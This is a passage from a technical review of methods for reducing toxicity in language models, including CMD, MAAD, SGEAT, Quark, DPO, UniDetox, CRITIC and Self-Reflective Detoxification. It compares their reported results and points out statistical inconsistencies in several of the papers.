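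The final version reports a nine-to-one ratio of toxic to harmless prompts in its 10,000-prompt test set, but its averages fit the one-to-nine ratio given in the first version. For unmodified GPT2-XL, the results were 79.75% on toxic prompts and 2.2% on harmless ones, and 0.1 · 79.75% + 0.9 · 2.2% gives 9.96%, the reported overall figure. The final version also says that its ratio matches the original dataset, but about 22% of that dataset's prompts are toxic.

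The overall scores depend on the share of toxic prompts in the test set. For GPT2-XL, the final version gives an overall toxicity probability of 5.50% in one table and 0.32% in two others. The trained model scored 17.0% on toxic prompts. If those made up a tenth of the test set, its overall score would have to be at least 1.7%, and if they made up nine tenths, at least 15.3%. So 0.32% is impossible in either case, and 5.50% is possible only in the first. The separate results for toxic prompts are therefore safer to rely on than the overall ones.

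Even those need caution, because the starting figures look odd. Tang and colleagues say they drew the standard 25 continuations per prompt, yet they report only 2.2% for GPT2-XL on non-toxic prompts. Gehman and colleagues measured 48% for the smaller GPT-2, and Surana and colleagues got 4.2% even from single continuations. *From Chaos to Cure* (Shang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured 58% for GPT2-XL on 10,000 random prompts from the same collection, compared with Tang and colleagues' 10%.

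Drawing fewer continuations could explain the low score on non-toxic prompts, but not the score of about 80% on toxic ones. Perspective scoring the prompt together with the continuation would explain both. A toxic prompt would then put most texts over the threshold whatever the model wrote, while a harmless prompt would keep most of them below it. This would also explain why DExperts and GeDi, which leave the prompt unchanged, barely improved the scores on toxic prompts.

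This is only a possible explanation, but if correct, it would change what the main result means. CMD replaces the toxic prompt with a harmless one, so its toxicity score would fall even if its continuations were no less toxic than before. Scoring only the continuations, for every method, would show whether this explanation is correct.

### A written procedure

CMD gives the model a form of recognition, because the model learns to classify a context as toxic or not and mark the words responsible without a detector attached. The 92.65% figure is recall, the share of segments labelled toxic by Perspective that the model also finds. It shows that the model reproduces Perspective's judgement of short, mostly explicit segments, but it does not measure how well the model detects insults made of harmless words or how often it marks harmless text as toxic.

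The first version allows a rough estimate of the false alarms. LLaMA-7B classified whole prompts correctly 90.75% of the time. If Tang and colleagues measured this on their test set, a model that called every prompt harmless would have scored 90%. Suppose the trained model caught 93 of every 100 toxic prompts. Among 1,000 prompts, 100 of them toxic, it would make about 93 mistakes, of which 7 would be misses and 86 false alarms. Nearly half of the prompts it flagged would therefore be harmless. The model would only reword these prompts, but a user might still get a continuation of a sentence they didn't write.

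The model avoids toxicity at least partly by carrying out the procedure. It has learned to write a verdict, a masked context and a rewrite, and then to continue from the rewrite. Making it continue the toxic context directly would test how much it avoids toxicity without these steps. If toxicity returned to its level before training, the training would have taught the model the procedure and little else. If toxicity stayed low, the contrastive term or the clean targets would have taught the model to avoid toxic text even in a toxic context.

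When the model writes out the steps, a developer can read them to see whether it missed an insult, replaced it badly or wrote a toxic continuation of a harmless rewrite. A model trained on filtered data produces no such record.

Writing out the steps also takes time, because the model copies the prompt twice and adds the fixed phrases. For a 12-token prompt and a 20-token continuation, it has to write about 75 tokens instead of 20, and the number of extra tokens grows with the context. Tang and colleagues limited the output to 512 tokens, so a toxic context of more than about 230 tokens would not fit twice. Their prompts were single sentence openings. A long conversation would need a different method, such as rewriting only the toxic sentences.

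### Teaching the steps to a separate model

Shang and colleagues use similar training data but leave the main model unchanged. Their method, MAAD, trains a module called the Detoxifier, built on LLaMA-3.2-1B. After the main model responds to the original prompt, the Detoxifier reads the prompt and response, then writes a harmless prompt and a corrected response.

The training data is built by scoring every segment of one to three tokens by how strongly it affects a toxicity classifier, then masking those that score above the sentence's average. Some segment will exceed the average in almost any sentence, including a harmless one, so this rule can locate the most toxic part of a sentence but can't determine whether the sentence is toxic. A language model such as ChatGPT fills the gaps, and each edit must have a toxicity score of at most 0.2 and a similarity to the original of at least 0.8.

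The Detoxifier's training also does more to prevent false alarms. In the first fifth, the model learns to copy the prompt and response unchanged, and it learns to correct them only after that. Without this stage, it tended to revise responses that were already fine.

| Main model | Random prompts | Most toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, unchanged | 0.584 | 0.921 |
| GPT2-XL with MAAD | 0.071 | 0.243 |
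| GPT2-XL with MAAD, segments found by ChatGPT | 0.130 | 0.306 |
| LLaMA2-7B, unchanged | 0.594 | 0.961 |
| LLaMA2-7B with MAAD | 0.059 | 0.262 |

These are toxicity probabilities. As in CMD, the results were worse when ChatGPT also had to find the toxic segments, which Shang and colleagues attribute to ChatGPT locating them imprecisely. Detoxifier was trained on text from GPT2-XL but worked with the other models without further training, including a version of GPT-3 whose weights the researchers could not access. For that version, it lowered expected maximum toxicity on random prompts from 0.453 to 0.172.

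A developer who serves several models may prefer this arrangement, because one training run covers all of them. But only the Detoxifier has learned the procedure, so the main model is as toxic as before without it. GeDi and DExperts have the same limitation.

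## Training on a classifier's verdicts

CMD and MAAD write out a corrected prompt before the final text, which uses extra tokens each time. Training can also build a detector's judgements into a model's weights without those judgements appearing in its output. The detector's scores then determine which texts the model trains on, which replies it learns to give, or which of two continuations it learns to favour.

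### Training a model on its own cleaner text

Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, have a model write its own training corpus. The best version of their method, SGEAT, works as follows:

1. The model writes documents without a prompt. The researchers take the least toxic ones, cut them in half, and use the first halves as prompts.
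2. The model continues these prompts for up to 1,000 tokens at a time, until there are 100,000 documents.
3. Perspective scores the documents, and the researchers keep the cleaner half.
4. They fine-tune the model on that half for three passes, using the ordinary next-token loss.

The loss contains no toxicity score, so Perspective affects the weights only through the choice of documents. A model that learned this corpus perfectly would generate text with the same distribution as the documents that remained after the more toxic half was removed.

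The table shows toxicity probabilities for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Perplexity is measured on held-out human text, and accuracy is an average over nine language tasks.

| Method | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 59% | 90% | 51% | 10.2 | 54.3 |
| Further training on clean web documents | 43% | 79% | 33% | 10.4 | 54.7 |
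| SGEAT | 37% | 77% | 26% | 11.2 | 54.4 |
| Resampling, up to four draws | 39% | 78% | 28% | 10.2 | 54.3 |
| SGEAT with resampling | 21% | 58% | 11% | 11.2 | 54.4 |
| DExperts | 18% | 47% | 11% | 19.9 | 46.2 |

SGEAT did slightly better than resampling, which can take four times as long to generate text. It also beat training on a corpus of clean web documents three times as large. Wang and colleagues think a model learns more per document from its own text because that text covers what the model is likely to write. DExperts reduced toxicity much further, but it left the model with worse perplexity and accuracy than an untreated model a tenth its size.

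SGEAT had little effect when the prompt was toxic. One likely reason is that its training documents start from harmless openings, so they contain few examples of a hostile opening with a harmless continuation. CMD's training data consists largely of such examples.

SGEAT also worked less well on larger models. Toxicity probability fell from 57% to 30% in the model with 126 million parameters, but only from 59% to 43% in the one with 530 billion. Two more passes over the data lowered the largest model's toxicity probability to 39%, but its accuracy then dropped by 5.8 points instead of 2.0. Training small added layers instead of the whole model was a better compromise, with a toxicity probability of 41% and an accuracy loss of 1.3 points.

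Perspective both selected the training data and scored the results, so Wang and colleagues also asked 187 people to rate continuations from 19 models and model variants. The average human ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with Perspective's. However, out of every 25 continuations, the raters saw only the one that Perspective had scored highest. If a model had learned to write insults that Perspective misses, the raters would have seen few of them.

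### Replacing a chatbot's unsafe replies

In a dialogue dataset, a developer can replace an unsafe reply instead of discarding it. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) uses this method to build a "baked-in" safety layer. When a safety classifier flagged a training example, the researchers replaced the target reply with a non-sequitur that changed the subject, which taught the chatbot to do the same in similar conversations. They replaced the reply in only some of the flagged examples and discarded the others, because otherwise non-sequiturs would have made up too much of the training data. Choosing how many replies to replace also let them control how often the finished chatbot changes the subject.

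Annotators estimated how many people would find each reply unsafe. When the researchers added the safety layer to a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot by fine-tuning, annotators put 7.8% of its replies in the worst category, unsafe to more than half the population. The figure was 11.1% when the researchers trained the chatbot with the layer from scratch. Raters found both versions about as engaging as the original chatbot.

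The alternative is a two-stage system that keeps the classifier in use and outputs a random non-sequitur whenever the classifier flags something. It needs a second model, but the developer can update the classifier without retraining the chatbot. It may also be safer, since Welbl and colleagues found that an output filter reduced toxicity more than their strictest data filter did.

A random change of subject can be a poor reply. In an example from *SaFeRDialogues* (2021), one speaker says that women belong in the kitchen and the other objects that this is sexist. The 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot defends the remark as a matter of biology. With a classifier attached, it suggests talking about backstroke, which is harmless but ignores the objection. A version trained to accept such criticism apologises and promises to reflect. The quality of a baked-in reply therefore depends on the replacements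 the developer writes, which can suit the conversation better than a random change of subject.

### Sorting continuations by score

SGEAT uses the scores only to keep or discard a document. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, use more of the information in them. Their method goes through a cycle:

1. GPT-2 Large continues 85,000 prompts, and Perspective scores the continuations. The reward is 1 for a harmless text and 0 for a toxic one, with values in between.
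2. The researchers sort all the continuations by reward, divide them into five equal groups, and give each group its own reward token.
3. The model trains on each continuation with its prompt and reward token in front.
4. The model writes new continuations after the token for the best group. These join the collection, and the cycle starts again.

For a prompt x and a continuation y from group k, training maximises

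log p(y | x, r_k) − β · Σₜ KL(p₀ ‖ p)

Here r_k is the reward token, p is the model in training and p₀ is the original model. The second term sums the difference between their predictions at each token, and β sets how strongly this term keeps the model close to the original.

The groups depend on how toxic the continuations are relative to one another, so the two cleanest out of ten get the best token even if all ten are toxic. As cleaner continuations join the collection, a text has to be cleaner to reach the top group. Korbak and colleagues instead assigned their control tokens once, to a fixed corpus.

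Quark reduced toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.520 to 0.035 when the best token was placed before each prompt. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reduced it to 0.044 with the same reward. On story openings, which were not in the training data, Quark reduced it from 0.610 to 0.018.

Human raters saw a smaller difference. They judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%, with no clear difference in the remaining 72%. This gap is unsurprising, because toxicity probability depends on only the worst of 25 continuations.

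Quark's fluency advantage over DExperts is much smaller than it appears from the reported perplexities. Lu, Welleck and colleagues list 12.5 for Quark and 32.4 for DExperts, but they copied the second figure from Liu and colleagues, who measured 25.5 for the unmodified GPT-2 Large. The same model scored 11.3 in the Quark experiments. Relative to these starting points, perplexity rose by 11% with Quark and 27% with DExperts.

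### Preference pairs and DPO

For direct preference optimisation (DPO), a detector scores two continuations of the same context x. The less toxic one becomes y⁺ and the other y⁻, so DPO uses only the order of the two scores.

The method starts from a goal much like Quark's, which is to earn a high reward r while staying close to the original model p₀. The model that best achieves this goal is

p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

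where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log [p*(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

DPO assumes that y⁺ wins a comparison with probability σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the two rewards and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The term with Z(x) is the same for both continuations, so it cancels. A developer can therefore train the model p directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, by minimising

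L = −log σ( β · log [p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)] − β · log [p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Suppose β = 1. Before training, p and p₀ are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If training makes the harmless continuation twice as probable and the toxic one a quarter as probable, the difference between the logarithms is log 2 + log 4 = log 8, so σ is 8/9 and the loss falls to 0.12. With β = 0.1, the same change would lower the loss only to 0.59, so training would push the model further from the original.

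The loss would also be 0.12 if the harmless continuation became half as probable and the toxic one a sixteenth as probable. DPO can therefore make both continuations less likely, and the lost probability goes to other texts that the detector may never have scored.

Ranking two texts only by which scored lower also leaves out how toxic the better one is. A pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 trains the model towards the text that scored 0.8, even though that text is very probably toxic. A developer can avoid this by discarding pairs in which neither text scores below a threshold.

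DPO's results depend heavily on the model. In Li and colleagues' experiment, DPO reduced toxicity far more in the model trained on both clean text and 4chan posts than in the one trained only on clean text.

### Learning from a toxic copy

A developer can also make a model more toxic on purpose and use it as a negative example. Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Leashing the Inner Demons*, gave GPT-2 Large very toxic prompts, collected 130,000 of the resulting documents, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on them. This is a form of self-distillation, because the copy learns from text the original generated. Perspective scores determined which prompts counted as very toxic, but no detector selected the documents.

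The researchers then use the copy to steer the original. At each step, they take the original model's k most probable tokens and sample one with probability proportional to exp(−v), where v is the toxic copy's score for that token, so tokens that the copy scores highly are unlikely to be chosen. With k = 10, average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 fell from 21.6 to 14.0 on story prompts and from 49.2 to 26.1 on toxic prompts. The story prompts are the fairer test, because the copy had apparently trained on continuations of the same toxic prompts.

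Like DExperts, this method leaves the original model's weights unchanged. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, use a similar contrast to write training data, which can change the weights of any model:

1. They fine-tune a copy of GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech from DynaHate.
2. They generate text by choosing each token with a probability proportional to p_base / p_toxic, the ratio of the original model's probability to the toxic copy's. To keep the text coherent, they exclude any token that the original considers less than a tenth as probable as its top choice.
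3. They collect 640 texts of up to 256 tokens and fine-tune other models on them.

Suppose the original model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.2 and "driver" 0.1, while the toxic copy gives them 0.6 and 0.05. The ratios of original to toxic probability are 1/3 for "idiot" and 2 for "driver", so "driver" goes from half as probable as "idiot" to six times as probable.

The researchers call this dataset distillation, a name for compressing a large dataset into a few synthetic examples that have a similar effect in training. Here, the aim is the opposite effect. Let τ be the change in GPT-2 XL's weights caused by training on hate speech. For a small change,

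log p_base(x) − log p_toxic(x) ≈ −τ · ∇ log p_base(x)

The gradient on the right is the direction training on text x would move the weights. Texts with a high score therefore tend to move the weights away from the toxic copy. This argument applies to a single training step on GPT-2 XL. It does not explain why the texts should work on a model with a different architecture, where τ has no counterpart.

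The distilled texts look ordinary. One published example is a rambling article about a football coach that immediately repeats its description of her duties. The distilled texts have an average Detoxify score of 0.003, but unfiltered text from GPT-2 XL already averages 0.008, so any special effect must come from something less obvious than the absence of insults.

### How well the distilled text transfers

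Lu, Isonuma and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the distilled text at two learning rates, which determine how far each training step moves the weights. They also fine-tuned the models at the lower rate on plain text from GPT-2 XL. The table shows toxicity probability on ToxiGen prompts, as scored by Detoxify.

| Model | Unchanged | Plain GPT-2 text, low rate | Distilled text, low rate | Distilled text, high rate | DExperts |
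|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

At the high rate, the text from GPT-2 XL worked better on the three larger models than on GPT-2 XL itself. It also reduced toxicity towards people with disabilities, a group not covered by the hate speech used to train the toxic copy. Perspective's scores also fell, from 0.42 to 0.14 for LLaMA2-7B. DExperts did better than UniDetox on Falcon-7B according to both detectors, although the paper describes UniDetox as the best method on all the larger models.

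The low-rate results cast doubt on whether the contrast with the toxic copy matters most. At that rate, distilled text beat plain GPT-2 text by only 0.02 to 0.06, even though the models trained on it for 5,000 steps instead of 2,000. Most of the improvement appears only at the high rate, where the researchers report no results for plain text. Strong fine-tuning on any harmless text might achieve much of the same effect.

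The high rate also has drawbacks. Training runs for 3,000 steps of eight texts each, which repeats every text about 37 times. LLaMA2-7B's output became much less varied, and the ratio of distinct word pairs to text length fell from 0.42 to 0.24. Its MMLU score fell from 41.7% to 36.3%, a loss of about a third of its margin above guessing. The perplexity of its output improved from 8.6 to 7.7, but this doesn't mean the writing got better, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

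Models that have already had safety training may gain less. The chat version of LLaMA2-7B started at 0.39. Its score fell to 0.24 with the high rate, but rose to 0.44 with the low rate and to 0.48 with plain GPT-2 text. Further training on ordinary text apparently undid some of the model's safety training. DExperts reached 0.23 without reducing the MMLU score.

Like UniDetox, HSPD uses 640 texts, and it was tested on the same prompts. *Detoxification for LLM* reports that fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B on HSPD's rewritten hate speech reduced its toxicity probability to 0.16 and lowered its MMLU score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.29 and 5.5 points for UniDetox. Text that stays close to the hate speech it replaces may work better than unrelated harmless text.

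### Comparison with a component that stays attached

Shang and colleagues compared MAAD, whose Detoxifier stays attached during use, with methods that change the main model's weights. They tested the methods on GPT2-XL with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and used similarity to measure how well the text fit its prompt.

| Method | Toxicity probability, random prompts | Toxicity probability, most toxic prompts | Perplexity of output, random prompts | Similarity to prompt, random prompts |
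|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.584 | 0.921 | 32.6 | 0.506 |
| Further training on clean text | 0.254 | 0.582 | 40.3 | 0.435 |
| UniDetox | 0.212 | 0.418 | 31.8 | 0.512 |
| DExperts | 0.257 | 0.525 | 59.1 | 0.418 |
| MAAD | 0.071 | 0.243 | 26.2 | 0.531 |

MAAD did best on all four measures. The Detoxifier has the advantage of reading a complete response before correcting it, while a model without such a component cannot revise words it has already generated. UniDetox came second among these methods on toxicity and needs no extra model during use.

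The absolute figures may not carry over to other experiments. Further training on clean text more than halved toxicity probability here, but Wang and colleagues found that it fell only from 59% to 43% in a model of similar size.

The methods in these experiments differ in what they require during use and in their drawbacks. Perplexity on human text measures how well the trained model predicts people's writing, while perplexity of output measures how well another model predicts the trained model's writing.

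| Method | Needed during use | Effect on fluency, ability or speed |
|---|---|---|
| SGEAT (1.3 billion parameters) | Nothing | Perplexity on human text up 10% |
| Baked-in chatbot | Nothing | About as engaging as before |
| Quark | A reward token | Perplexity of output up 10% |
| DPO, in the experiment by Li and colleagues | Nothing | Perplexity on web text up about 12% |
| UniDetox, high rate | Nothing | Less varied text, MMLU down by 0.7 to 5.5 points |
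| Self-detoxification by Xu and colleagues | A toxic copy of the model | 42% more time per token |
| MAAD | The Detoxifier | Perplexity of output down 19%, but a second model rewrites the prompt and response |

### Whether these models can recognise toxicity

The experiments with SGEAT, Quark and UniDetox measured how toxic the models' writing was, but not how well the models recognised toxic text. Tang and colleagues tested recognition after SGEAT and found that it had got worse. Training on harmless text gives a model no practice in distinguishing it from toxic text.

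The methods that train on both good and bad examples might do better, and a developer could test them without prompting the model for a verdict. For Quark, Bayes' rule would apply as it does to Korbak and colleagues' control tokens, but with five reward tokens instead of two.

After DPO, developers can compare continuations y of the same context x by their scores, β · log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)], where p is the trained model and p₀ is the original, but they have to keep the original model to calculate them. For a chatbot with baked-in safety, one could count how often it changes the subject in toxic and harmless conversations.

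ToxiGen's implicit statements would suit such tests, because a model that had learned only to avoid particular words would do badly on them.

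## Self-correction with and without an outside detector

A model that can recognise toxic text could use this ability on its own drafts. In self-correction, the model writes a draft, gets feedback on it and writes a revision, and the cycle can repeat. For a prompt x, a draft yᵢ and feedback cᵢ, the model draws its next version from

P(yᵢ₊₁ | x, yᵢ, cᵢ)

In external self-correction, the feedback comes from a detector, a person or another model. In intrinsic self-correction, the model writes the feedback itself or gets only a general instruction to be less toxic.

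Comparing a model's self-correction with and without an outside detector tests whether the model has internalised the detector, because its weights are the same in both cases. If the model revises as well without the detector as with it, the detector's feedback adds nothing. If it revises well only with the detector, it can repair toxic text but can't reliably find it. If it fails even with perfect feedback, it will also fail without any, as *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) argues about small models.

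### Revising with Perspective's scores

Despite its title, *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (Welleck et al., 2022) used a second model to revise the text. As with MAAD, the model that wrote the drafts was left unchanged. It was GPT-2 Large, and another copy, fine-tuned as a corrector on pairs of texts selected using Perspective scores, revised each draft up to three times. Toxicity probability fell from 0.520 to 0.026, slightly below Quark's 0.035.

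Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, trained no model at all. They tested ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, on 1,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts:

1. The model continues the prompt.
2. Perspective scores the continuation for overall toxicity and for six attributes, such as insult and profanity.
3. The program turns the highest attribute score into a sentence, for example "The text has 39% toxicity of insult".
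4. The model reads this sentence and writes a new continuation.
5. The cycle stops when overall toxicity falls below 10%, or after four revisions.

In the version without the tool, the language model estimated the toxicity scores itself.

| Model | Source of feedback | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No revision | 0.325 | 0.192 | 14.5 |
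| ChatGPT | Perspective | 0.173 | 0.040 | 15.7 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.339 | 0.223 | 17.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | No revision | 0.344 | 0.210 | 14.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | Perspective | 0.180 | 0.045 | 14.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | 0.353 | 0.227 | 15.2 |

With Perspective, toxicity probability fell by about four-fifths. Without it, toxicity probability was slightly higher for both models than if they had never revised. The increase is too small to show that revising did harm, since chance alone can move a rate by two or three points with 1,000 prompts, but there is no sign of a benefit either. CRITIC's averages can't show whether the models changed their drafts little or improved some and made others worse. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) cites research that counts corrected errors separately from right answers made wrong.

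Perspective may have helped mainly by rejecting bad drafts, so the improvement does not establish that these models could repair toxic text but not find it. Perspective scores were used both to decide when to stop revising and to evaluate the final text, which gave the model up to five attempts to get a good score from the same detector. Simple resampling has the same advantage, and it worked well for Welbl and colleagues without giving the model any feedback. Gou and colleagues found that feedback did better than resampling for question answering, but they did not make this comparison for toxicity.

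The version without the tool was also a hard test of recognition, because a model that was good at telling an insult from a harmless remark could still be bad at rating the insult's toxicity as a percentage.

### Self-Reflective Detoxification

*Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, published in January 2026, tests newer models and asks them for a yes or no instead of a percentage. Its method, Self-Reflective Detoxification (SRD), also uses the model's corrections to train it:

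1. The model continues 8,000 ToxiGen prompts, then reads its own text and picks out the expressions it considers toxic. The most frequent words become its *signal list*.
2. The model continues further prompts while a program compares each new word with the list. If the word is not on it, the model keeps writing.
3. If the word is on the list, the program asks the same model whether the text is toxic.
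4. If the answer is yes, the model rewrites the text and continues from the new version. The original and the rewrite form a preference pair.
5. DPO trains the model towards the rewrites and away from the originals.

The signal list saves computation because the model judges its text only when a listed word appears, not after every word. A five-word list from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was "lazy", "stupid", "threat", "hate" and "terrible". Two other models listed "not", because flagging a phrase like "are not capable of being civilized" adds all its words to the count. A harmless sentence containing "not" triggers only one extra check, but a toxic sentence without any listed word is a bigger problem because the model never checks it. From 6,000 prompts, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct produced 514 pairs with a list of five words, 4,621 with 50 and 4,919 with 100, and the researchers chose 50.

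The researchers used no outside detector to build the pairs, and used Perspective only to score the results. But the models' judgement came partly from their developers, who had already trained them to follow instructions and avoid harm. The researchers also wrote three sample rewrites for the prompt, one of which turns a complaint that students are lazy into a remark that they may benefit from more support. The prompt includes an instruction to focus on growth instead of criticism, so the method may teach a model to soften criticism as well as remove abuse.

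### Judging well and writing badly

Before training, the researchers tested separately whether models could recognise toxic text and whether they could avoid generating it. They asked the models to label 10,000 ToxiGen texts as toxic or not, then to continue 4,000 ToxiGen prompts. A continuation counted as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.5.

| Model | Harmless texts called toxic | Toxic texts missed | Toxic continuations |
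|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.1% | 0% | 39.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.7% | 4.1% | 37.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4.7% | 9.5% | 33.7% |

The paper summarises recognition as "AUC", which is 0.995 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. AUC normally measures how well a detector's scores rank toxic texts above harmless ones across all thresholds. Here the models answered only 1 or 0, which gives one threshold, so the reported figure equals the average of the two accuracy rates, (100% + 98.9%) / 2 ≈ 99.5%.

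Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct therefore labelled almost every text correctly, yet two in five of its continuations were toxic. In the table, the model that made the most mistakes as a judge wrote the least toxic text, which suggests an inverse relation, but four models are too few to establish one.

Continuing a text, unlike detecting toxicity in it, does not require the model to judge it. The model can simply continue the text in kind, as it learned to do in pretraining. In one published example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was prompted with a list of hateful statements about Native Americans and continued it in the same form.

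Another comparison in the paper supports this explanation. The researchers told the models to reason step by step about how to respond safely before they replied to 3,000 toxic prompts. Only 0.07% to 1.25% of the replies were toxic, compared with over 30% without the instruction. The paper treats the remaining toxicity as a weakness of step-by-step reasoning, because 0.00% of SRD's rewrites were toxic, but the drop from over 30% is more striking. These models could avoid toxicity when told to, but didn't do so by default. Some of the replies may have been refusals, which would count as non-toxic.

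The near-perfect recognition is also specific to ToxiGen. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had an AUC of 0.689 on 10,000 tweets from ImplicitHate, a collection that people annotated for implicit hate speech, compared with 0.929 on ToxiGen. Guessing would score 0.5. ToxiGen is easier partly because GPT-3 wrote the statements in a fairly uniform style. Some texts in the published examples also combine two or three statements, which gives the model more evidence than a single tweet would. The gap between what a model recognises and what it avoids may be smaller for text written by people, because recognition is worse there.

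### What training on the corrections changed

At most 0.02% of the rewrites scored above 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the rewrites and compared the results with fine-tuning on ParaDetox and on the DetoxLLM data. The table shows the share of toxic continuations on ToxiGen prompts and the learning rate for SRD, in millionths.

| Model | Before | ParaDetox | DetoxLLM | SRD | SRD learning rate |
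|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% | 5.0 |

After training, all four models produced less toxic text even without the signal list, the checks or the rewriting step, so training moved some of the procedure's effect into the weights. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it moved about half of the effect. The procedure produced almost no toxic text, while the trained model still produced it one time in five. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test did not fall.

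How much a model improved seems to depend on its learning rate. The four results follow the order of the learning rates, with the highest rate giving the least toxic model. Differences in learning rate also make the comparison with the other datasets uneven. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on SRD at ten times the rate they used for ParaDetox. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives the fairest comparison, because SRD had the lowest rate there and still did best. The comparison is also uneven because SRD's training prompts came from ToxiGen, like the test prompts, whereas the other two datasets contain different kinds of text.

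SRD training on ToxiGen prompts reduced Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's share of toxic outputs by three-quarters on ToxiGen, but only by a fifth (from 9.2% to 7.3%) when the model continued toxic sentences from ParaDetox. The paper calls the ParaDetox result strong generalisation, but most of the benefit appears to be tied to prompts like those in training.

SRD's comparison with CMD avoids this problem because both methods started from the same 6,000 ToxiGen prompts. In this separate test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the unmodified model wrote toxic text in 26.8% of cases, compared with 14.4% after training on CMD data and 11.4% after training on SRD data. CMD had an advantage because Perspective, which graded the outputs, had also helped to build its data, yet the model's own judgements proved at least as useful. The test compared only the two ways of building data. It does not show which complete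 method is better, because CMD's original model also writes out a verdict and a cleaned prompt whenever it is used.

It is less certain that SRD improved recognition. On ImplicitHate, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 75.7% to 84.0%, and the paper concludes that the model became more sensitive to toxic content. But its "AUC" rose only from 0.689 to 0.709. If that figure is again the average of the two accuracy rates, their sum rose by about 3.9 points. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the same two rates and rose by 8.3 points, so at least one rate must have risen by at least that much. In that case the other fell by at least 4.3 points, meaning the trained model either missed more hate speech or raised more false alarms. If most of the tweets were harmless, it missed more hate speech.

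### The argument that self-correction is superficial

Other research examines models that correct themselves on instruction alone. It began with *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023), which found that models trained on human feedback produced less harmful output when told to, and that this ability appeared at about 22 billion parameters. The experiments concerned stereotyping, bias and discrimination, so they are not direct evidence about rude or abusive language. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) later found the ability in models with 3.8 billion parameters after suitable safety training, but also found that models of every size did badly when the instructions were unethical.

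A model can correct a biased answer without recognising the bias. BBQ, the bias test used in much of this research, includes questions such as which of two people lacks empathy, after a story that gives no way to tell. In these ambiguous cases, the right answer is always that there isn't enough information. A model told to avoid stereotypes could learn to pick that option every time without working out who the stereotype is about.

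In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Guangliang Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue that intrinsic self-correction is superficial in this sense. (The DExperts paper is by a different Liu.) They gave Mistral-7B, a model without safety training, prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and told it to make its answer less toxic over up to ten rounds. Perspective's toxicity scores fell, but two observations made them doubt that the model had recognised the problem.

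First, for 87% of 300 prompts, the model kept its earlier answer, including the toxic phrase, and added harmless sentences to it. In one case, the answer reported that the American goalkeeper Hope Solo had been suspended for calling the Swedish team "a bunch of cowards". The next version repeated this and added that many people had found the statement toxic and that Solo had apologised. Such additions could lower the toxicity score of the whole text without removing the insult.

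The second concerns the model's activations. A probe compared them with a direction associated with toxicity. In the later layers, the values ranged from 0.98 (least toxic) to 1.03 (most toxic) on a scale from 0 to 2. On a bias test, the activations still showed bias when the instruction contained the right answer and the model got every question right.

Neither observation is conclusive. The Hope Solo sentence reports an insult without endorsing it, and the added text calls the insult toxic, so the model seems to have recognised the toxicity. Deleting the phrase would also have removed the reason for her suspension. The toxic prompt remains in the model's context during every revision, so traces of it should be expected in the activations however good the revision is. The bias result suggests the same, since the measure barely differed between a wrong answer and a right one. Liu and colleagues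 call superficiality a hypothesis, admit that it is hard to define, and note that they tested only one 7-billion-parameter model.

### Tests of the argument since then

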